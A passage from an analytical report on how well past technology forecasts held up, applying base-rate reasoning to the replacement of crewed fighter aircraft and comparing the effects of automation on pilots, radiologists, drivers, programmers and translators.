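| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |

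Scores for individuals vary even more. Dan Luu checked the records of well-known futurists. He put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3 per cent and found other people's predictions too vague to score.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doubts that anyone can learn much from such audits. He commissioned Mullins's study for a grant-making foundation and still found it hard to interpret. Old forecasts are often vague. One from 1964 predicted "wide access" to a central data store, which could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether it meant thousands of users or billions. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so readers usually can't tell how confident they were in the forecasts that failed. There is also usually no baseline to show how hard the questions were, and Muehlhauser finds the random-guess baselines of Fye and Mullins unconvincing.

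His objections apply equally to the favorable score of 0.76. Differences between types of forecast within a single study are more reliable, because the same assessors applied the same rule throughout. Albright found, as did Kott and Perconti, that forecasts about handling information were more accurate than forecasts about physical machines, and an uncrewed fighter needs both kinds of technology.

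### AI progress that came early

Recent forecasts about AI have often underestimated the pace of progress, the opposite error from those about combat aircraft. In 2022, 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) took part in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the first 38 known outcomes. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent.

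Forecasts in the same tournament were far too optimistic about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The specialists' median forecast was that plants would capture 600,000 tonnes in 2024, but they captured about 10,000. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue.

Over a single year, people have forecast AI test scores quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI. Their median forecast for the best score on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems by the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the best system got 40.7. They were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory, and erred in both directions. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annual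 revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, but overestimated threefold the number of Americans who would name technology as the country's main problem.

The biggest surprise came in mathematics. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. In 2025 a panel of more than 330 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to. Their median estimate was about 20 per cent by 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*) and 60 per cent by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

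OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. A week earlier, the company had set its system to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," one of its researchers said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's Claude model to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the six. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the 17-million-line proof with several checking programs.

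An event with a 20 per cent chance happens one time in five, so judged on this question alone, the panel may not have been badly wrong. But other AI forecasts have also been too low. In spring 2026 the panel's experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. A test published on 8 May, before the survey closed, already put the figure at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

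Surveys about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, have moved in the same direction. The median date was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers had learned from progress or were repeating an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. Only the newer median fits that habit, since the older one was more than 40 years away. A habit of keeping AGI equally far off would also have made the median date later over time, but it became 14 years earlier.

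### What 69 years without the event should do to a forecast

A simple way to learn from a record of failure goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance of happening every year, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible at the start.

Averaged over all those values, the chance of seeing n years without the event is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of seeing n + k such years is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), the chance that n years without the event will be followed by k more. The chance that the event happens within those k years is therefore k/(n + k + 1).

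In the 69 years from the British white paper of 1957 to 2026, crewed combat aircraft did not become obsolete. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that they become obsolete within the next ten years at 10/80, or 12.5 per cent. The chance reaches 50 per cent only after 70 years, in 2096.

The rule also implies that the early decades of failure should have lowered expectations a great deal. In 1957, with no record to draw on, it would have given the forecast a 91 per cent chance of coming true within ten years, which is absurdly high and results from the rule's generous starting assumption. The figure would have fallen to 48 per cent by 1967 and 24 per cent by 1987. Another year of failure now lowers the ten-year figure by less than two-tenths of a percentage point.

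The answer depends heavily on when the count begins.

| Start of the count | Reason for choosing it | Years without the event | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Arnold's forecast | 81 | 10.9% |
| 1957 | British white paper | 69 | 12.5% |
| 2000 | Congress's goal for uncrewed strike aircraft | 26 | 27.0% |
| 2020 | Software beats a pilot in a simulated dogfight | 6 | 58.8% |

Which of these dates to use is a matter of judgment. Starting in 1945 or 1957 makes sense if missiles and learning software are versions of the same idea. Someone who thinks the contest became serious only when software could fight would start in 2020, but that leaves so few years of evidence that the result depends mostly on the starting assumption. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the institute's interview, faced the same choice with the prize problems. One solution in the 25 years since the prizes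 began looks more encouraging than one in the century or so that the problems had existed on average.

The definition of the event matters as much. If the event is a large air force retiring its last crewed combat aircraft, it has not happened since 1957. But New Zealand retired its combat jets in 2001 to save money and did not replace them. A loose definition would count that case, so the definition has to require that uncrewed systems take over the work.

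If the event is the loss of one major role by crewed combat aircraft, it has happened at least twice since 1957, in nuclear delivery and in watching the ground near the front line. With two events in 69 years, the general form of Laplace's rule gives about a 33 per cent chance of another within ten years. The chance of ten years without one is (68 × 69 × 70)/(78 × 79 × 80), or 67 per cent.

Mayland's low forecast for 2027 will prove right because of how the panel defined a solution, even though AI has solved two of the problems. A solution counted only once the institute that awards the prizes had recognised it, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave a solution by 2027 only a 2 per cent chance, and one by 2030 a 40 per cent chance. The proofs came in 2026, too late to be recognised by 2027.

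Known plans should also override the rule. The US Air Force does not expect to fly its first F-47 until 2028. To retire every crewed combat aircraft by 2036, it would have to scrap the F-47 almost as soon as it entered service. The chance of that must be far below 12.5 per cent, however capable software is by then.

### When the chance rises from year to year

Laplace's rule is least reliable when the technology is improving, because it treats 1960 and 2026 as equally good opportunities. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). By 2025 it had gone 166 years without a proof, so the rule would have put the chance of a proof the next year at 1/168, or 0.6 per cent. The Navier–Stokes problem had been open for roughly 90 years, which gives 1.1 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about one in 15,000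 of solving both in the same year, but that assumes the two were unrelated, when in fact the same kind of technology had become good enough for both.

Judging the rule only by the year in which it failed would be unfair, because someone who used it to bet against a proof would have won in each of the previous 166 years. But a long record of failure looks much the same whether success is about to become likely or will never come.

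In a hypothetical case, the yearly chance of replacing crewed fighters is 1 per cent for the next four years and doubles every four years after that. Replacement then has an 18 per cent chance of happening within ten years and a 73 per cent chance within twenty. If the yearly chance stayed at 1 per cent, the figures would be 10 and 18 per cent. If the same doubling pattern extended into the past, with the chance halving every four years further back, 69 years without replacement would have been 96 per cent likely. Those 69 years would also have been 93 per cent likely if the yearly chance had always been 0.1 per cent, but at that rate the chance of replacement in the next ten years is only 1 per cent.

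One of these two possibilities makes the event 18 times as likely as the other over the next decade, but the historical record can hardly distinguish between them, so other evidence is needed. For flying skill, the move from a simulator in 2020 to ordinary F-16s in 2026 suggests that the chance is rising. There is much less evidence that a large air force is becoming more likely to stop buying crewed fighters, since the United States and China are both developing new ones.

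### Multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate the chance that a large air force will stop ordering crewed fighters is to list everything that has to happen first. Software might have to find and fight an enemy who hides and deceives it, even when jamming cuts its link. The government might have to permit enough attacks without individual approval. Uncrewed aircraft might have to cost less than crewed ones for the same work, and factories might have to build enough of them. The service's leaders might also have to cancel the next crewed type.

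If each of these six steps has an 80 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or 26 per cent, so the full sequence is unlikely even though each step is likely. Small changes in the estimate for each step also change the result considerably. It rises to 53 per cent if each step has a 90 per cent chance, and falls to 12 per cent if each has a 70 per cent chance.

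However, the steps are not independent. Better software would help with both deception and jamming, and success in war would make politicians and generals more willing to rely on it. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that software improves quickly, and that each step has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding if it does and a 57.5 per cent chance if it improves slowly. Each step still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all six succeeding rises to 46 per cent. If all six always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80 per cent.

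The overall probability also rises when a step can be achieved in more than one way. An air force could overcome jamming with either a data link that resists it or software that needs no link. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of working, at least one would work 96 per cent of the time, raising the overall probability from 26 to 31 per cent. If all six steps had a second route as good as the first, it would reach 78 per cent. Real alternatives seldom fail independently, so the gain would be smaller.

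A list of the steps needed for an event can make it look too unlikely or too likely. Its author may overlook a route, as anyone who analysed Northrop's winged missiles in 1948 might have overlooked the ballistic missiles that took over from the bombers. The author may also overlook an obstacle, such as the European air traffic rules that kept American drones from flying regularly in the 1970s. Splitting one step into several can make almost any event look improbable, unless the estimate for each step assumes that the earlier ones have succeeded.

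### Three ways to be wrong

A technology forecast can fail because nobody could build a machine that did the task by the stated date. It can also be partly right and still fail, either because the machine worked but its intended users did not buy it or use it widely, or because the machine took over one task while people kept the others.

Mullins uses flying cars to illustrate the difference between capability and adoption. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, but one that they would be commonplace by then did not. Mayland expected a similar gap for driverless taxis. His median forecast was that they would provide 2.2 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the panel's experts expected 7.3 per cent. He thought the experts had paid too little attention to regulation and to the work of expanding from city to city.

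To sort a forecast, start with its original wording and write down the machine, the tasks it was to take over and the date. If there is no date, choose one and state it, because otherwise the forecast may simply be early. Then answer these questions in order:

1. Had anyone shown by that date that the machine could do at least one of the tasks in realistic conditions? If not, the forecast was wrong about capability.
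2. Had the intended users bought it and relied on it for that task? If not, the forecast was wrong about adoption.
3. Did people still do other tasks that the forecast covered? If so, it was right about a role but wrong about the whole job.

The British white paper of 1957 gave no date for replacing Fighter Command's aircraft with missiles, so this report judges the forecast by the situation in 1970. The aircraft had two tasks, which were to destroy bombers and to identify and escort unknown aircraft. By 1970 the Bloodhound missile could destroy bombers, and the Royal Air Force relied on it to do so around its launchers, so the forecast was right about the first task. It was wrong about the job as a whole, because Lightning crews still identified and escorted unknown aircraft.

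This result depends on writing down the tasks first. Someone who considered only identification would say the missile lacked the capability, while someone who considered only shooting down bombers near its launchers might call the forecast correct. The answers can also change with the date. In 1957, before the missile's service trials, the forecast would have failed the first question.

How much an old failure should count against a new forecast depends on why the old forecast failed. If the machine was not capable enough, the failure matters much less once a newer machine can do what the old one could not. The Lightning Bug's poor navigation in the 1960s is weak evidence about an aircraft that can compare the ground below with stored images. A forecast that failed because the technology was not adopted as expected remains relevant while the cause persists, and American weapon programmes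 are still slow. When a forecast wrongly said that machines would take over a whole job, the next forecast should be checked against the tasks that people kept. Anyone who now claims that software will replace fighter pilots should explain how it would handle unidentified aircraft, which the Bloodhound could not do.

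## Comparison with other skilled professions

Fighter pilots kept their jobs through seven decades of forecasts that they would lose them, though other aircrew lost theirs. Forecasters have since set dates for machines to match or replace people in several professions on the ground. Fighter pilots kept their jobs partly because of the nature of skilled work and partly because of the unusual way fighters are bought.

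### The aircrew who disappeared

A B-17 bomber of the Second World War carried ten people: two pilots, a navigator, a bombardier, a radio operator, a flight engineer who also operated a gun turret, and four other gunners. The B-2 of the 1990s carries two people, and the F-35 carries one.

A long-range airliner of about 1950, such as the Lockheed Constellation, could have five people in the cockpit. The radio operator sent and received Morse code until voice radio worked well enough over long distances for pilots to talk to controllers themselves. The navigator fixed the aircraft's position over the ocean from the sun and stars. From about 1970, inertial navigation did the same job by measuring every acceleration since take-off. The flight engineer watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems on a separate panel until computers could monitor them and alert the pilots to faults. In 1981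 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets, and the Boeing 767 entered service with a crew of two the next year.

Each piece of equipment did only part of a job, and pilots took over the rest. They talked on the radio, typed positions into the navigation computer and responded to the fault displays. The equipment had made these tasks small enough to add to the pilots' existing work.

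Regulations and old aircraft slowed the removal of flight engineers from airliners. Until 1965, American rules required a flight engineer on any airliner above 80,000 pounds. Even after 1982, airlines seldom rebuilt old cockpits, so many flight engineers kept working until their aircraft retired. Concorde still carried a flight engineer when it stopped flying in 2003.

Airliner cockpit crews shrank from five people in 1950 to two in 1982, and airliners still have two pilots in 2026. A straight-line projection of the earlier decline would have predicted no crew by about 2003. The decline stopped at two because each pilot checks the other's decisions and can take over if the other collapses, which the crew members who were removed did not do.

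### Airliners with one pilot

As a modest next step, aircraft makers have proposed that one pilot fly alone for about two and a half hours during the cruise on a long flight while the other sleeps. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. Airlines could then carry two pilots on some flights that now need three or four.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German researchers to assess whether having only one pilot at the controls for part of a flight would be as safe as having two throughout. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) used interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments for their *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

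The most obvious problem is a pilot falling ill. An earlier simulation suggested that a colleague notices after 90 seconds on average, sometimes from slight signs such as sweating or an illogical input. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are not yet as accurate. A second pilot who has just been woken can think poorly for up to 35 minutes. The experimenters told pilots to wait 15 minutes after waking before helping, and most found this hard to do.

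A pilot flying alone has nobody to check their work. In one simulated emergency, the pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back. A lone pilot may also need the toilet during the shift. The solo shift in the experiments lasted 150 minutes, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average.

Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned, so nobody could judge how well those systems would compensate for the missing pilot. The study therefore shows only that the manufacturers have not proved their case, and they might still do so. But Rutten and colleagues also found little reason to hurry, because they expected no economic benefit unless regulators extended the hours that pilots may work, and airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training.

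AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that EASA had decided it needed more research and new cockpit technology before going further. The agency called the bigger step of flying a whole airline trip with one pilot "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. Airbus responded that pilots would "remain at the heart of operations". The pilots' federation, IFALPA, opposes both ideas. Its members' jobs are at stake, but researchers without that interest reached a similar view of the evidence.

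In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) increased the number of pilots required on certain Cessna Citation business jets by ending a 40-year-old exemption that let one person fly them. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) puts the number affected at roughly 1,250 aircraft. The agency cited safety and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later its head supported looking for another way to allow such flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). One person had been able to fly these jets for decades, so the dispute is over rules and habits rather than the equipment's capabilities.

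### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most, a period that ended in 2026.

The number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10 per cent since Geoffrey Hinton predicted their obsolescence, according to an economist cited in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay rose 9 per cent in a year to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology posts, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

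Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and in that sense he was partly right. The Works in Progress article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (September 2025) describes programs that beat radiologists in tests at finding particular diseases. But most of the programs answered one question about one type of scan, and their accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans the developers had not used.

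Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was worse than his forecast. It was the equivalent of what Jack Northrop had warned against in 1948, when he said it would be suicide to stop building bombers before missiles had been proven. American hospitals offered 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025. If earlier intakes were about that size, taking no trainees since 2016 would have left the country short of several thousand more radiologists.

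Radiologists do more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that reading scans took 36 per cent of their time. A reader objected that the total included meals, teaching and hands-on procedures, so the share must be higher for a radiologist who mainly reads scans.

Cheaper scans also create more demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at Vancouver General became 98 per cent more productive with CT scans within a year. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 per cent. Suppose AI read every scan instantly and the rest of the work grew in step with the number of scans. Each scan would take 64 per cent as much of a radiologist's time as before, so with 60 per cent more scans, hospitals would need 2 per cent more radiologist time. If AI also did half of the remaining work, they would need only about half as much time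 as they did originally. Growth in demand that protects a profession from partial automation may be far too small to protect it from more complete automation.

American rules and insurance also keep doctors involved. The main government health programmes pay for a reading only if a licensed physician gives the final interpretation. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes by itself, because one fault could harm thousands of patients. Developers who retrain an approved program need new approval, so hospitals often use older technology than laboratories have.

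These barriers have limited adoption. A 2024 estimate put the share of radiologists using any AI at 48 per cent, and in a 2025 survey only 19 per cent of those trying it reported a high degree of success. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* lists AI's uses in radiology as ranking scans by urgency, improving images and helping to summarise reports. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) found that by May 2026 the tools still needed so much checking that they were not relieving workloads.

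A change in September 2026 makes it risky to assume that record will continue. The German company Vara won the first European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Vara estimates that about 97 per cent of mammograms are normal, according to Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026), and at least one radiologist still reads any that are unclear. In most European screening programmes two people read every mammogram. If the software cleared 70 of every 100 and two radiologists read each of the rest, human readings would fall from 200 to 60.

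That would displace people from a role on the scale that missiles did in nuclear bombing. It might also reduce pay. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the breast radiologist Wendie Berg warned of "dramatic shifts in compensation", since many of her colleagues are now paid by how much imaging they read.

Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, raises a different worry, that AI may take over the routine work beginners learn from. He cites a shortage of about 600 staff around San Francisco, but these are the technologists who operate the scanners, so the figure provides little evidence about the doctors Hinton had in mind.

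### Drivers

Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year, but none were. AI researchers were more cautious. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reported their median forecast that machines would drive trucks better than people by 2027.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. On 11 November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to offer rides on city streets. Because the cars all run the same software, a mistake by a few can stop them all, whereas a state can suspend one bad driver's licence without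 affecting other drivers. One crash similarly stopped flights of the YFQ-42A for six weeks. Shared software also means that a single correction can improve every car at once.

Unlike radiology software, a robotaxi does a taxi driver's main task from start to finish, and the company that runs it can be held responsible for a crash. That makes drivers easier to replace than radiologists, and companies can replace them one city and one type of road at a time. Trucking has changed less, and the United States still has more than two million heavy-truck drivers.

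### Programmers and translators

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. But his forecast was only about writing code, and programmers also decide what to build, check that it works and keep it running.

Faster coding therefore raises output less than it seems to. If programmers spent 40 per cent of their time writing code, a tool that wrote all of it instantly would let them finish at most two-thirds more software, because the other 60 per cent of the work would remain. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* makes a similar point about work in general, expecting AI to take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not whole jobs.

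Translators have had the least protection. In the 2017 survey, researchers expected that by 2024 machines would translate about as well as someone fluent in both languages but untrained as a translator. That forecast was about right. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36 per cent of translators said they had lost work to generative AI and 43 per cent said their income had fallen, though people who had lost work may have been more likely to reply. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) used employment data instead and found that translator employment grew more slowly in the parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more.

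A customer who wants the gist of a letter can use a free translation program without anyone's permission, and is the one harmed by a mistake. Courts and immigration offices often require a certified translation, which keeps a person involved, but most text is never submitted to them.

| Profession | What machines do now | Who must approve | Who answers for errors | How fast users can change the tool | Did demand grow? |
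|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter pilots | Much nuclear delivery and surveillance | Governments | Commanders and the state | Decades for aircraft, less for software | Rises and falls with wars and budgets |
| Airline pilots | Morse, navigation, engine monitoring | Aviation regulators | Airline, crew and manufacturer | Decades for cockpits | Yes |
| Radiologists | Single findings, sorting, some normal mammograms | Medical regulators and insurers | Usually doctor and hospital | Months or years, with new approval | Yes |
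| Drivers | Whole taxi rides in some cities | State and national regulators | Company running the cars | Days for software, years for cars | Yes, for ride-hailing |
| Programmers | Most coding at leading AI companies | Usually only the employer | Company selling the software | Days | Too early to tell |
| Translators | Routine text | Usually nobody | Often the user | At once | Yes for text, less for paid human work |

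Translators, whose replacement needs the fewest outside approvals, show the clearest losses, while pilots and radiologists, whose replacement needs the most, have kept their jobs. Six professions are too few to prove a rule, particularly since people discuss these six because their stories are striking.

### Why AI could spread faster than uncrewed fighters

An air force that keeps each fighter for 30 years replaces about a thirtieth of its fleet each year. Even if it started buying only uncrewed aircraft, it would need 15 years to convert half the fleet. By contrast, a company can give all its staff a new AI system within days and replace it with a better one a few months later.

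Fighters also have very few buyers. Suppose each possible buyer has a 5 per cent chance of adopting a new system in any year. With one buyer, there is a 60 per cent chance that it still hasn't adopted the system after ten years. With 1,000 independent buyers, about 50 adopt it in the first year, and the rest can learn from their results. Law firms and translation agencies also have many rivals that can take their work by adopting sooner, while an air force has none within its own country.

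Enemy deception and jamming were among the hardest problems for uncrewed aircraft. Most professionals do not face an enemy trying to do either, and these problems hardly affect a program that summarises contracts.

A single AI system can also do many kinds of work, whereas a hospital with older radiology tools may need dozens of programs to cover one doctor's day. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that companies can pay people to record themselves doing any task and then train AI on the recordings. He therefore sees no reason to think any human task is out of reach, including managing other AI systems. If he is right, displaced workers could not move to the remaining tasks the way pilots did, because AI would soon do those too.

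AI also writes much of the code that AI researchers need, so each generation of systems can speed up work on the next. Uncrewed aircraft never helped design their successors. If AI's share of the research keeps growing, forecasts based on the past rate of improvement will underestimate future progress.

### Why it could be slower, or stop at part of the job

The best case for slower change holds even if AI keeps improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect such improvement and call the technology transformative. But they argue that the speed of change will depend on people and organisations, which have to change how they work before a new capability has much effect. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Two of the three had made the argument at greater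 length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term does not imply small effects.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and ask how regulators could speed up drug testing without weakening its protections. In their view, the delays are real but people can shorten them, so a long delay in one profession need not recur in another.

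They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved very fast, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Much of a professional's value lies in open-ended work, such as deciding which question to ask or noticing that a client has described the wrong problem. The gap weakens the argument from faster AI research, though perhaps only for now, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

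Theahura's recordings would be least useful for rare events. Airline pilots seldom deal with an engine failure and a sick colleague at once, so there is little to record. Making software more skilled also would not by itself settle who pays for its mistakes, which a legislature or an insurer has to decide.

The two sides differ most over whether anyone can bypass organisations that are slow to change. A new translation agency can undercut established agencies by doing without translators, but a new hospital must employ licensed doctors until the law changes, however good its software is. Kapoor and colleagues are therefore most convincing about licensed professions and least convincing about work where a newcomer needs only customers. Vara's clearance showed, however, that even licensed work is not permanently safe.

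### A checklist for dated claims

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The answers here are about his warning, but these six questions apply to any claim that machines will take over a profession by a certain date.

1. What has to happen, and by when? Half of the jobs have to go by May 2030. "Could" makes the claim almost impossible to disprove, so a fair test needs a firmer version, with an official count of entry-level office jobs in May 2025 to measure against.
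2. Does AI already do the tasks in ordinary work, outside tests? It does for much coding and routine translation. For open-ended work the evidence is much weaker, but beginners get less of that.
3. Who can refuse, and who pays for mistakes? In most offices the employer decides alone and bears the cost. Trainee doctors and some others need a licence or a supervisor's signature, which gives them more protection.
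4. What is left of the job, and will people want more of it? Junior staff often do the parts that are easiest to check, so less may be left for them than for their managers. Demand may grow, as it did for scans, but employers could meet it with experienced staff and software.
5. How fast would the change have to be? Halving the number in five years means losing 13 per cent a year. Employers could manage much of that without dismissals, because people leave entry-level jobs quickly and need not be replaced. If the number had not fallen at all by December 2026, it would have to drop by about 18 per cent a year from then on.
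6. What does the speaker gain? Anthropic sells AI, and a warning about its power also advertises it. On the other hand, such warnings invite regulation. Amodei has since argued that AI may also expand some kinds of work, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes.

These answers make the claim more plausible than Hinton's was. Few regulators stand in the way, employers can change their software in days, and they can shrink a junior workforce simply by hiring less. Still, for half of all such jobs to disappear in five years, AI would have to replace beginners in many occupations at about the same time. Heavy losses in a few occupations, such as junior programming and routine translation, seem more likely than the loss of half the jobs overall. If the claim is right and losses are steady, about a third of the jobs will be gone by May 2028. A fall of less than a tenth by then would be strong evidence against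 the claim, though not proof, because adoption could still accelerate.
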